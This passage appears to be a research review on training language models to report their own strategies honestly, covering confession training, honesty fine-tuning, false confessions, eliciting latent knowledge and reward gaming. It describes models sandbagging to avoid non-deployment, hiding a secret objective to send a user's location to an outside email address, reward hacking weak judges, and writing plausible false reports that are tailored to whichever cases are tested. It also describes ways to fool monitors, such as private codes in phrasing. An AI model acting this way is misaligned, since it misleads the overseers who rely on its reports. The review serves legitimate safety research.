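The researchers warn that their method may discourage strategies that work well but are hard to describe. Suppose a model handles borderline requests well by weighing many small details of wording and context, and the best three-sentence rule it can state predicts 80% of its responses. If it instead refused every request containing the word "bomb", a short rule could predict all of its responses. Behaviour training would reward the cruder strategy more, unless another reward offset the difference.

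Explanation training puts less pressure on the model to change its behaviour, because it rewards only the stated rule and penalises changes in the model's responses. A model with a complicated strategy could then keep that strategy, but it would have to give an incomplete report.

The researchers say that the loss of performance was limited in their experiment. Accuracy on MMLU stayed within about two points of the original 62%, but with only 200 questions the margin of error is about 7 points, so the test could have missed a small loss. More importantly, the model never had to state a rule for answering MMLU questions, so training put no direct pressure on the strategies it used for them. The result shows that training did not badly damage the model's general knowledge, but it provides little evidence about how training affects strategies that are hard to describe.

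A better test would use a task such as chess, where a good move may depend on patterns that are hard to explain. Researchers could train one model only to find good moves and another to find good moves that also fit its stated rules, then compare how well they play.

Research on readable solutions gives some reason to expect that rewarding models for stating rules that match their behaviour would make their answers less accurate. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024) trained models to write maths solutions that a weaker model could check. The trained models were more accurate than the starting model, but less accurate than a model trained only for correct answers. The paper calls this loss a *legibility tax*.

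*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) leaves the model that solves the problem unchanged and trains a second model to rewrite its solutions. The rewritten solutions are easier to check and no less accurate. Training a separate copy of the model to write the strategy reports, as Li and colleagues did for internal features, might also preserve accuracy.

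## Rewarding an honest account separately from the answer

In 2025, Manas Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI put separate rewards for the answer and the report into practice with *confessions*. A confession reports whether the model followed its instructions rather than what strategy it used, which makes it much easier to check.

### The report and its judge

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes the format. After the model answers, it receives a system message (an instruction from the developer, not the user) to write a three-part report. First, the model lists every instruction and goal its answer should have met, including unstated ones. It then analyses whether the answer met each one, and finally lists any ambiguities and difficult judgement calls.

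In one example, a user asked for a letter from a famous chef trying a new sport, with sentences alternating between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" after its first sentence and "(18)" after its second, but in the published version these sentences have 11 and 19 words. In its confession, the model reported that it had described the sport as asked but had failed to meet the word counts.

A judge model scores the confession on whether it lists all the goals, analyzes them accurately, and covers the uncertainties. That score never affects the reward for the answer. The judge sees the user's request, the answer and the confession, according to *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, a summary of the research. It has no label for whether the model really complied.

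The judge does not see the chain of thought. Four of the researchers wrote a follow-up post, *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026). In replies to readers, they explained that showing the judge the chain of thought didn't seem to help much, and that they wanted a method that would still work if chains of thought became unreadable.

OpenAI trained a version of its reasoning model GPT-5 Thinking in this way, using relatively little computation and data. According to ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, the researchers asked for confessions in 25% of training, and then rewarded only the confession. Barak and colleagues compare the method to a tip line that pays wrongdoers for turning themselves in and lets them keep the proceeds of the crime. If the newsletter is right, the model never earns both rewards for a single answer, but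 an admission still doesn't reduce its reward.

### How often the model confessed

OpenAI tested the model on datasets designed to provoke misbehaviour, such as cheating on a coding task or inventing facts. On average, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess only 4.4% of the time. This seems to be a share of all answers, not of violations. If so, a model that broke its instructions in 8% of answers and confessed to half of those violations would have a slightly lower rate, 4%.

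How often the model admitted to a violation is more informative. *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth* reports that it did so at least half the time in 11 of 12 evaluations. eWeek's *OpenAI Unveils 'Confessions' Method to Make AI Models Honest* gives a figure of nearly 90% for some hacking tests. For five evaluations of hallucination, in which models state invented facts, the summary gives a full breakdown:

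| Answer | Confessed | Did not confess |
|---|---|---|
| Contained a hallucination | 39.2% | 2.9% |
| Contained none | 11.0% | 42.2% |

These shares add up to only 95.3%, so figures calculated from them are approximate. The model confessed to about 93% of its hallucinations, but it also confessed to hallucinating in about 21% of the answers that contained none. About one in five of its confessions was false.

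Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after a newer, somewhat improved training run. When the model had misbehaved, training made it more likely to name the misbehaviour as the reason it had failed an objective, and less likely to write only that it was unsure whether it had misbehaved. Training changed the confessions little when the model had behaved well.

This improvement is useful, but a model that moves from "I'm not sure" to "I failed" may be checking its answer more carefully rather than becoming more honest. The tests gave the model reasons to misbehave in its answer, but apparently little reason to lie about it afterwards. OpenAI attributes almost all the remaining misses to confusion, such as an ambiguous instruction or an unnoticed mistake. If the model rarely concealed anything deliberately before training, there was little concealment for training to remove.

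### A judge that could be fooled

The chef's letter comes from an experiment in which OpenAI deliberately used a weak judge to grade both answers and confessions. The judge was bad at counting words, so the model learned to write the required word count after each sentence. The weak judge's ratings of the answers kept rising while a stronger evaluator's ratings fell.

The confessions improved, even though the same weak judge scored them. By the end of training, the model admitted to nearly 100% of its failures. A model could reach that rate by confessing every time, but Barak and colleagues report that the confessions were also highly accurate when the answer complied.

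They think this happens because an admission is easier to verify than an answer. To assess the letter, the judge has to count the words in every sentence, but to assess a confession that the first sentence doesn't have 12 words, it only has to count the words in that sentence. The experiment is good evidence for this kind of violation, which anyone can see in the text once it has been pointed out, but it provides no evidence about violations that leave no trace in the answer.

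### Whether honesty is the easiest way to earn the reward

Barak and colleagues argue that honesty is the "path of least resistance". They assume that the model faces no penalty for admitting to a shortcut, and that a true confession is easier to write and verify than a convincing false one. If so, training should produce honest confessions before successful lies.

They give the example of a programming problem so hard that an honest attempt has a 10% chance of passing the tests, while cheating has a 50% chance. Rewarding answers that pass therefore favours cheating. Suppose the judge of the confession would also accept a false one half the time. Rewarding confessions that the judge accepts still favours honesty if it accepts true ones more than half the time. In general, the judge can be easy to fool as long as it is more likely to accept a true confession than a false one.

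A model can confess without losing reward only while the developer keeps the reward for confessions separate from the reward for answers. If the developer starts penalising answers because of what the model confessed, the model again has a reason to conceal. According to the newsletter, this could make confessions less effective. Barak and colleagues also accept that a model with long-term goals might try to shape its confessions if it knows they are monitored. They hope to make honesty a reflex that the model can't suppress. Such a model might still put misleading material into its own context before confessing, and they don't yet know how to prevent this.

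The claim that true confessions are easier to verify depends on what the judge can see. In an example from a reader of the post, a model subtly tampers with a measurement. The judge has a 0.1% chance of noticing the tampering if the model doesn't mention it, but a 5% chance of misunderstanding an honest explanation and marking it inaccurate. The model would then earn more on average by confessing to a few minor faults and leaving out the tampering.

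Barak and colleagues replied that they were exploring ways to give the judge more computation than the model, and were adding a heavy penalty for leaving out tampering. In the reader's example, if the model loses one point when the judge misunderstands an honest explanation, it loses 0.05 points on average by disclosing tampering. It loses 0.001 times the penalty by staying silent, so the penalty would have to exceed 50 points to make disclosure worthwhile. The reader instead suggested a large bonus for the most serious true admission, and thought this would probably work when the judge had more than a 20% chance of understanding the admission.

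The argument also assumes that the model knows what it did. The loan experiment did not show that the model could state what role nationality played. Barak and colleagues acknowledge that models may not know every factor that influenced their output. The researchers also don't know whether a model's confessions about its own answers are more accurate than its confessions about another model's answers. Without that comparison, they can't rule out that the confessions come from rereading the transcript, which any capable model could do.

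Another reader argued that training would favour this. A model can learn to report what it did, or to predict what a human reviewer would conclude from the transcript. Both produce the same confession when the transcript shows the violation. If the transcript doesn't show it, a model that predicts the reviewer's conclusion would report no violation, and a judge with the same evidence would accept that. Another suggestion was to create tasks with hidden ways of cheating that the developer knows in advance, so that the judge can recognise a true confession. This resembles planting a strategy and raises the same doubt about transfer.

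### Training a model to admit its mistakes

In a second line of work, researchers began with models that lied when questioned. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 770 short exchanges about school-level facts. The model gave a wrong answer in half of the exchanges, and in all of them it then said truthfully whether its answer was right.

The researchers tested the model on long tasks in which the system prompt gave it an objective and told it to keep this confidential. In one task, the user wanted help organising a day trip, and the hidden objective was to send the user's location to an outside email address. When asked afterwards whether it had a hidden objective, the original GPT-4.1 always denied it. The fine-tuned model almost always admitted it, and falsely admitted to one at most 1% of the time when it had none. Under further questioning, the fine-tuned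 model revealed between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task, while the original model revealed none.

This is a large effect from simple training, but the task required little self-knowledge because the model could read the secret objective in its context. The model also reported the objective whether or not it had acted on it. Training also made the model less likely to follow the system prompt when it conflicted with the user's instructions, from 72% of the time to 61%. A model that follows system prompts less often is more likely to reveal what they tell it to hide. The researchers think this contributed to the result but was probably not the main cause.

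They also found that the choice of training examples mattered. When they trained the model only on the admissions and supplied the wrong answers ready-made, it no longer revealed any details of its objectives. GPT-4.1 could already tell whether such answers were true about 99% of the time, so these examples gave it almost nothing to learn. Training it to give the wrong answers as well made it less truthful about them, which training on the admissions could then correct. This is another reason to doubt that confession training made GPT-5 Thinking more honest, since it may already have been confessing honestly in most of its training examples.

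In another experiment, Li and colleagues used very hard questions to which the model consistently gave the same wrong answer, so it presumably believed that answer. Training the model to correctly call the answer false mostly eliminated the benefit, while training it to call the answer true restored much of it. A consistency reward could have the same problem. If the checker wrongly rejects a report the model has good grounds for, the model learns to write what the checker expects instead of what it believes.

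### A channel reserved for honesty

In *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (2025), Wang, Treutlein and colleagues tested honesty training at Anthropic on five kinds of dishonest behaviour. Their training examples showed a model admitting that its system prompt told it to deceive users, or that its previous answer had been a lie. Training on these examples raised the average rate of honest responses from 27% to 52%, and adding a prompt that encouraged honesty raised it to 65%.

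One of the five models is a closer match to the problem of strategy reports because its behaviour came from training rather than from its prompt. Researchers had trained this version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit the biases of reward models, for example by putting chocolate in recipes where it didn't belong, and to hide that it did so. After honesty training, it revealed this tendency in 36% of responses, compared with 10% when prompting was used instead. Wang and colleagues made the least progress on this model, and they are unsure how much it knows about its own goal.

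Wang and colleagues also tried to create an "honest-only" mode, marked by special tags, in which the model would keep its knowledge but lose its tendency to lie. This did not clearly work, because the model still sometimes lied in this mode, and training the mode to be honest also made its ordinary answers more honest. General honesty training was at least as effective. Giving reports their own label and training examples therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will treat them differently from its answers. OpenAI's confessions may separate reports from answers better, since OpenAI used reinforcement learning, while Wang and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning.

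*Split Personality Training* (2026) trains the honest reporter as a separate adapter and switches it off while the model answers. Training the reports therefore cannot change the answers, whereas in confession training it could.

### Confessing to things that never happened

Training a model to confess could also make it confess too readily, and even models without this training sometimes confess falsely. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Cooney, Africa and Irving asked models about traits they had not been trained to have. Llama 3.3 70B falsely confessed to four of these traits, including inventing citations and promoting itself, in response to 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions. Two Qwen models did so for at most 2.5%.

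A false confession can sound convincing. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) describes a control model that confessed to specific, sinister goals about maximising engagement and data, although researchers had given it no such goals. The details of its confessions depended largely on the question. A developer who counts only admissions would mistake this for successful training, so tests of self-reports need to include models with nothing to confess.

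Models trained to lie can also be misleading test cases. Cooney and colleagues found that many of them don't verifiably believe the opposite of what they say. If a model believes its false statement, an honest report would repeat that statement.

Skill at detecting lies also transfers poorly. On its alignment blog, Anthropic describes an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned open models to answer whether they had lied. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1. Training raised the models' score from 0.60 to 0.95 on familiar kinds of lie, but they scored only about 0.70 to 0.75 on new kinds.

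### What the model did and how it did it

In one of the confession tests, the model learns that its developers will not deploy it if it scores above 50%, so it may answer questions wrongly on purpose. After confession training, its reports on this test appeared to get worse. In most of the failed confessions, the model admitted to submitting wrong answers but did not say that it had done so to stay below the threshold.

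Barak and colleagues agree that confessions are currently better at revealing what a model did than why. They say a researcher usually has to intervene to find the reason, for example by running the same prompt without the threat. Their judge never sees counterfactual inputs like this. They planned to study the problem further before deploying confessions.

They also gave a monitoring model the confessions, alone or together with the chain of thought, and tested whether it could detect the influence of factors such as a hint. In many cases it did worse with confessions than with the chain of thought, although confessions sometimes helped. The researchers consider these tests a poor match for confessions, because following a hint isn't necessarily wrongdoing. A model might leave the hint out of a confession because no instruction prohibited using it.

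Reports of a procedure are even harder to check. Suppose a user asks for 147 + 255, tells the model to add in columns, and wants only the answer. The model looks one column ahead, guesses the carry and writes 402, which is the answer either method would give. If the model admits that it guessed, the judge has no evidence for this and may mark the report as inaccurate. Claiming to have added in columns is at least as safe, because it fits the answer and is what most people would expect, so the easiest way for the model to earn the reward is to give the schoolbook account.

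A developer could still use much of the method for strategy reports, but the judge would need evidence outside the transcript, such as the model's errors on other sums. The developer could also ask the model to include evidence in its report, as it does when it points to a sentence with the wrong number of words. A model that reports looking one column ahead could list sums it expects to get wrong, such as 246 + 155, and a program could test the model on those sums.

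## How a plausible but false report can earn the reward

A model that guessed the carry in 147 + 255 can report the guess, or it can falsely report adding column by column. A checker that sees only the question, the answer 402 and the model's report may accept either report. If it does, both earn the same reward, so training doesn't make the true one more likely, and which one the model gives depends on its existing habits.

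### When two reports earn the same reward

Suppose a model that looks one column ahead answers 402 in all 16 attempts at this sum. It falsely reports column addition ten times, truthfully reports guessing the carry once, and writes nonsense five times. The checker accepts everything but the nonsense. GRPO gives the 11 accepted reports the same advantage, so the update reinforces the false report ten times and the true one once. If each later attempt still has a 1 in 16 chance of giving the true report, about 36% of later groups of 16 won't contain it and so won't reinforce it.

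A model trained to report how it adds numbers will probably end up describing the method taught in school, even if it uses a different one. True and false reports earn the same reward when both match the model's output, so a model that already reports truthfully would keep doing so. But this also means that a high reward is no evidence that the reports are true.

A checker that makes mistakes can reward false reports over truthful ones. If it gives the wrong verdict on 5% of training cases, a model that always reports truthfully earns 95% of the available reward, while a model that has learned to predict the checker's verdicts and reports accordingly earns all of it.

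### The direct translator and the human simulator

The best-known version of this problem comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety organisation. The report describes a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond in a building full of sensors and machinery. One part of the AI, the predictor, calculates what the camera will show after a given series of actions. Some of those actions might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera but leave the picture looking the same. To predict the picture correctly, though, the predictor must somehow have taken the tampering into account.

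The developers add a second part, the *reporter*, which uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They train it on scenes simple enough for people to be sure of the answers, and hope it will also answer honestly about scenes people can't judge.

Two different reporters could get a perfect score in this training. The *direct translator* converts the predictor's internal account of the scene into human terms. The *human simulator* predicts what a person watching the video would believe. They agree on every simple scene, but if someone steals the diamond and tampers with the camera undetectably, the translator reports that the diamond is gone and the simulator reports that it is safe. Christiano and colleagues say it isn't obvious whether training would produce the translator or the simulator, but that if the people labelling the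 scenes ever make a mistake, training favours the simulator because it reproduces the mistake.

The essay *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* compares the outcome to a coin flip. For strategy reports, the odds of a true report are probably worse than even, because training data contains far more schoolbook explanations of arithmetic than descriptions of how models do it.

Strategy reports also differ from the diamond case in what the model has to represent. Christiano and colleagues ask about objective facts in the outside world, which the predictor needs to represent to make its predictions. A model that adds numbers has to use a method, but it doesn't have to represent which method it is using. Qwen3-32B, for example, learned to choose by its planted preferences well before it could report them accurately. For some strategies, the model may have no representation for a direct translator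 to translate, and a plausible guess would then be the best report it could give.

Even if the model does represent its method, people may have no words for it. *ARC's first technical report*, from the Alignment Research Center, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. A model that adds using hundreds of small rules about digits presents a similar difficulty, because no familiar label describes its method.

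### Later replies

The Alignment Research Center then invited proposals to solve the problem. According to its *ELK prize results*, it received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000. It also described how each main family of proposals could fail.

One family of proposals would reward reporters whose answers change when the predictor's internal state changes. This seems to favour the translator over the human simulator, which gives the same answer whenever the picture is the same. But a reporter could also earn the reward by using the internal state as a random number to pick one of the many stories that fit the picture. A strategy report could similarly vary with the model's internal activity and still be false.

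Another family of proposals would train a second AI to do some task using the reporter's answers, and reward the reporter if the answers were useful. The center replied that a reporter could give answers whose plain meaning was false and hide useful information in their phrasing. Rewards that depend on a simulator could have the same problem if the model and the simulator train together, because they could develop a private code in which "I carried the 1" means that the model guessed and "I carried a 1" means that it didn't. Such a code is much less likely if the simulator doesn't learn during training, though the model could still discover wording that happens to influence the simulator.

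Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalize the problem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, using diagrams of how an agent's training environment relates to its own picture of the world. They show that, under certain circumstances, developers can give an agent an incentive to answer honestly by providing correct feedback during training. For strategy reports, developers need to know the true strategy to give correct feedback, and they usually know it only when they have planted it in the model.

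The center was looking for methods that would work even in the worst case, so it counted even one imaginable failure against a proposal. Its counterexamples show that a false reporter could earn the reward, but not that training an actual language model would produce one. The experiments are better evidence on that question.

### Vague rules, then irrelevant ones

The clearest observed case of gaming is in *Self-CTRL*, which rewards a model when its stated rules match its behaviour. In early attempts, models often came to report following the principle "be safe" in every situation. The researchers note that this might be accurate, given the model's own idea of safety. But the rule fits a refusal and a helpful answer equally well, so it doesn't help predict which the model will give.

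The researchers responded by requiring more specific rules. They merged 46 overlapping principles into ten separate categories, so the model couldn't use one general principle for all of them. They also asked for concrete, testable criteria in at most three sentences, and told the model that every part of its answer had to be specific to the kind of request.

After explanation training, the model's stated rules became specific, but some had nothing to do with the request. One user asked for a company policy that would give the AI assistant ultimate control over which projects to prioritise. The model wrote such a policy both before and after training. None of the eight jurors thought the first policy complied with the model's stated rule. After training, the model's rule for requests about its capabilities and human control over AI prohibited instructions for hacking credit card systems,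 descriptions of suicide methods and instructions for physical harm, and all eight jurors thought the policy complied with it.

Another user wanted the assistant to settle a family's argument about holiday plans and declare that no further objections were allowed. The trained model drafted a decision. Its rule again listed credit card hacking and suicide, and all eight jurors again accepted it. The researchers selected these examples, so the examples don't show how common the problem was.

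These rules may even be true, since the model probably does refuse to explain how to hack credit card systems. They earn the reward by being irrelevant to the behaviour they are supposed to explain.

### Reports inferred from the answer

A model that reports its strategy after answering can guess the strategy from its answer. Suppose it adds 147 and 255 by looking one column ahead, which gives 402 half the time and 302 the other half. If it guesses from the answer, it will report column addition after 402 and looking one column ahead after 302. Half of these reports are false, but a judge with the same transcript would probably make the same guesses and accept them all.

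It isn't clear how often models work backwards from their answers to a plausible report. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* found that another model's explanations helped simulators predict a model's answers almost as much as the model's own explanations did. A model could therefore earn most of a reward based on such predictions without any access to its own computation, but this doesn't show that the models in the study had worked backwards.

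### Reasoning written to match the label

If the checker compares the strategy label with the chain of thought, a model can pass by making the two match. For example, it could settle on 402 as the answer to an addition problem by looking one column ahead, then write out a column addition that arrives at 402 and choose the label "column addition". The label would match the written reasoning and the answer, but not the method the model used to get the answer.

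None of the experiments described so far trained a model on this exact comparison, so the route is a conjecture, but there is separate evidence for parts of it. With CLARITY, the reasoning probably changed to fit many of the answers, and Qwen3-4B often invented reasons for decisions that Esakkiraja and colleagues had altered. A model trained against a monitor of its reasoning can also learn to hide an intention while still acting on it.

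*Deliberative Credit Assignment* proposes an untested way to remove the incentive to fool the judge. The total reward depends only on whether the model solved the task. The judge, a second model, reads the chain of thought and decides which steps receive that reward. The argument is that the model can't gain by fooling the judge, because that wouldn't change the total reward.

This argument seems too strong, because the reviewer still decides which sentences training makes more likely. In the loan experiment, a reviewer would probably have credited the sentences about income and expenses, since they appear to lead to the recommendation. Training would then have reinforced the misleading part of the reasoning, even though it earned the model no extra reward. The proposal itself lists reasoning that only looks causally structured as a possible failure.

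### Text that no longer does any work

Some researchers call text *vestigial reasoning* if it persists in a model's chain of thought after the model no longer needs it. Reinforcement learning can preserve such text because it reinforces everything in a successful output, including parts that contributed nothing.

Suppose that early in training, a model gets more sums right when it writes out the carries, so training makes it write them more often. Later the model learns to produce the answer directly, and the written carries no longer affect it. Outputs that include them still earn the full reward, so training does little to remove them. A report that the model uses column addition would have been true at first but would now be false, and a checker that reads only the text would still accept it.

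The loan model seems to be an example. When one of the researchers later had the trained model answer without writing any reasoning, it mostly gave the same recommendations. An earlier finding was that its recommendations largely depended on its written reasoning. Both results make sense if the model follows its written reasoning when there is some and uses the nationality directly when there isn't.

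This test shows that the model did not need the text. It is less clear why the text remained, because nobody tracked particular phrases during training to see whether they had once been useful. A length penalty might remove such text, but it would also discourage a model from including true details in its reports.

### Strategies that are easy to report

A model can also earn more reward by switching to a strategy that is easier to describe. Its report would then be true, so this isn't strictly gaming, but the model might become worse at its task. *Self-CTRL* warns of this possibility but does not observe it.

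If a model switched to a simpler strategy, the change would be hard to notice, because its reports would match its outputs more often and would pass even a good behavioural test. A fall in performance would be the sign of such a switch.

### Shorter explanations

Cheah and colleagues rewarded explanations for mentioning an inserted word only if the word had changed the answer. They looked for two kinds of gaming. The first was *risk-averse disclosure*, in which the model writes less so that it has fewer chances to mention something irrelevant. Explanations did become shorter after training, especially those that didn't mention the inserted word.

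Shorter explanations can earn the reward more often because they have fewer sentences in which the inserted word might appear. Suppose the word has no influence and each sentence independently has a 10% chance of mentioning it in passing. A six-sentence explanation would then avoid the word, and earn the reward, about 53% of the time, while a two-sentence explanation would do so 81% of the time.

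A short explanation that leaves out an irrelevant word isn't false, but the researchers acknowledge that it may also leave out context a person needs to judge the decision. They did not ask people to rate the explanations, so it isn't clear how much was lost.

The second kind was copying large parts of the question, so that the inserted word was certain to appear. To detect this, the researchers divided the number of distinct words the explanation shared with the question by the length of the explanation. If a 20-word explanation shares eight distinct words with the question, the overlap is 0.4. They found no significant increase in overlap in cases where the model had correctly mentioned an influential word.

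They conclude that their method avoids simple reward hacking. The overlap test penalizes wholesale copying, but a model only has to include one word to satisfy the word search that detects mentions. Adding that word to the 20-word explanation would raise the overlap from 0.40 to 0.43, which would be hard to notice. The overlap test also can't detect the flat denials that the word search accepts.

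### Habit or deception

A model can learn to give plausible but false reports without intending to mislead anyone. Reinforcement learning makes rewarded text more common, and the result can look like a cover story even if nothing in the model represents its real strategy. To deceive deliberately, the model would have to represent its real strategy and report a different one because it expected the checker to accept that report.

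The experiments show that rewards favour vague rules, irrelevant rules and short explanations. They provide no good evidence that a consistency reward has made a model deliberately deceive its checker. According to Anthropic, Claude 3.5 Haiku was imitating human writing when it said it had carried the 1, though that account also resembles a cover story.

A developer could test for deception by changing what the model is told about the checker. Suppose the model reports column addition when told that a judge will read its report, but reports looking one column ahead when told that a program will examine its errors on other sums. Then it evidently knew that it looked ahead and adjusted its report to the checker. If it reports column addition both times, the test is inconclusive, because the model may not know its strategy or may not believe what it was told.

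Whether a model gives false reports out of habit or to deceive affects which remedies are likely to work. More examples of accurate reports might correct a habit, but a deceptive model could learn to report accurately in situations that resemble those examples and continue to mislead wherever it expects no test.

### How often to test behaviour

Behavioural tests can catch false reports that a judge accepts, but they require the model to answer many extra questions, so a developer might use them on only some cases.

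Take an invented example in which a judge accepts a stock false story 90% of the time. It accepts a true account only 70% of the time, because the account is untidy and hard to follow. Training with this judge alone favours the story. A behavioural test, which compares the report with the model's errors on other sums, accepts the story 20% of the time and the true account 95% of the time. If the developer uses the test on a random share q of cases and the judge on the rest, the average rewards are

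story: 0.90(1 − q) + 0.20q = 0.90 − 0.70q,

truth: 0.70(1 − q) + 0.95q = 0.70 + 0.25q.

The two are equal when 0.20 = 0.95q, so the truth earns more once q exceeds about 21%.

| Share of cases tested | Reward for the story | Reward for the truth |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| 10% | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| 20% | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| 30% | 0.69 | 0.78 |

The threshold depends on how well the test separates the true report from the false one. If the test accepted the false report 60% of the time and the true one 70% of the time, the developer would have to use the test on more than two thirds of cases.

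GRPO would shift the threshold because it divides by the spread of rewards within each group. If the groups are large and all the reports on a question go to the same checker, the threshold is about 26% when nearly all the reports are the false story and about 11% when nearly all are true. Establishing honest reports would therefore take more testing than maintaining them.

The calculation also assumes that the model can't tell which cases the developer will test. If it can, it earns the most by telling the truth on those and giving the story on the others. With 30% of cases tested, this would earn an average of 0.92, compared with 0.78 for always telling the truth. The model could easily tell them apart in arithmetic if the developer tested only sums whose tens digits add up to 9, the only sums where the signature of looking one column ahead appears. To prevent this, the developer would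 have to send the judge sums of that kind too.

### What the defences leave open

Balancing the training cases prevents a model from earning a high reward with a fixed report. Without balancing, a model that adds in columns 95% of the time could always report column addition and be right 95% of the time. Cheah and colleagues balanced their cases for this reason, but balancing doesn't stop a model from learning which words usually matter. Balancing is also much harder for strategies, because the developer has to know which strategy the model used.

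Balance also can't help with behaviour that is missing from the training data. *Self-CTRL* predicts that its method will miss rare behaviours and patterns that take many samples to detect. The paper did not test the method on adversarial requests, where an accurate rule would be especially useful.

Requiring structured reports prevented ones as vague as "be safe", but the rules about credit cards show that a model can fill in the required parts with irrelevant details. Such rules can also pass later tests. After training on both rules and behaviour, the model's privacy rule prohibited hate speech. To test this rule, Gemini asked for a forum post mocking a minority's religious practices. A refusal would have counted in the rule's favour, but it would not have shown a user how the model handles personal data.

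Using several judges is meant to prevent one judge's interpretation from deciding the reward. If eight independent judges each had a 30% chance of accepting a bad rule, all eight would accept it only about once in 15,000 times. If they all made the same mistakes, all eight would accept it 30% of the time. The eight judges in *Self-CTRL*, all copies of one small model, accepted the irrelevant rules unanimously. The researchers also found it hard to make judges apply a rule instead of judging whether the response was good or safe by their own standards. They recommend larger judge models. Using judges from different developers would probably help too, but neither change would let judges detect a false report that fits everything in the transcript.

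Tests withheld from training show whether an improvement extends beyond the training cases. They should use a different checker as well as new questions. In *Self-CTRL*, the jury's scores rose on categories of request that the model had never trained on, but a rule about unrelated harms could satisfy the jury there too. The tests with Gemini are better evidence. However, the test in which Gemini wrote new requests was not completely independent of training, because the researchers chose their training settings partly by performance on a subset of it.

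Freezing the model's behaviour keeps it from switching to a simpler strategy. When *Self-CTRL* trained only the rules, it saved one response by the original model to each request and penalised changes that made this response less likely. But one response can't represent everything the model might have written, and the model could still produce it by a different method. Freezing also doesn't make a false report true, since it only keeps the behaviour the report should describe roughly the same.

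Checks on a model's internal activity can distinguish strategies that produce identical answers. Many researchers would use these checks only for evaluation, not for training, because rewarding a model for satisfying a probe may change what the probe detects without making the reports more accurate. The Alignment Research Center raised a related problem with proposals to penalise a reporter for relying on too many parts of the predictor. Working out what a person will believe sometimes takes fewer parts than working out what is true, and the penalty would then favour a human simulator, which reports what a person would believe, over a reporter that gives the true answer.

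Even a check kept out of the reward can become less reliable if the developer retrains until a model passes it. Suppose an internal test wrongly passes a model with false reports 10% of the time. If every model gives false reports and the results are independent, there is about a 65% chance that at least one of the first ten will pass. Internal tests such as attribution similarity are also still imprecise.

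*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes using what the model knows about its checkers. The model is trained under oversight of varying quality, and the developer tells it how good the oversight is each time. In deployment, the developer asks for the response that an ideal evaluator would prefer. For strategy reports, this could work if the model learned that better checkers accept fewer false stories and extended that pattern to a checker that can't be fooled. But the model might instead learn to write for a reader somewhat more careful than those it trained with. These two lessons would lead to different reports only when the model's real strategy left no trace that such a reader could find, and in those cases the developer couldn't tell which lesson the model had learned.
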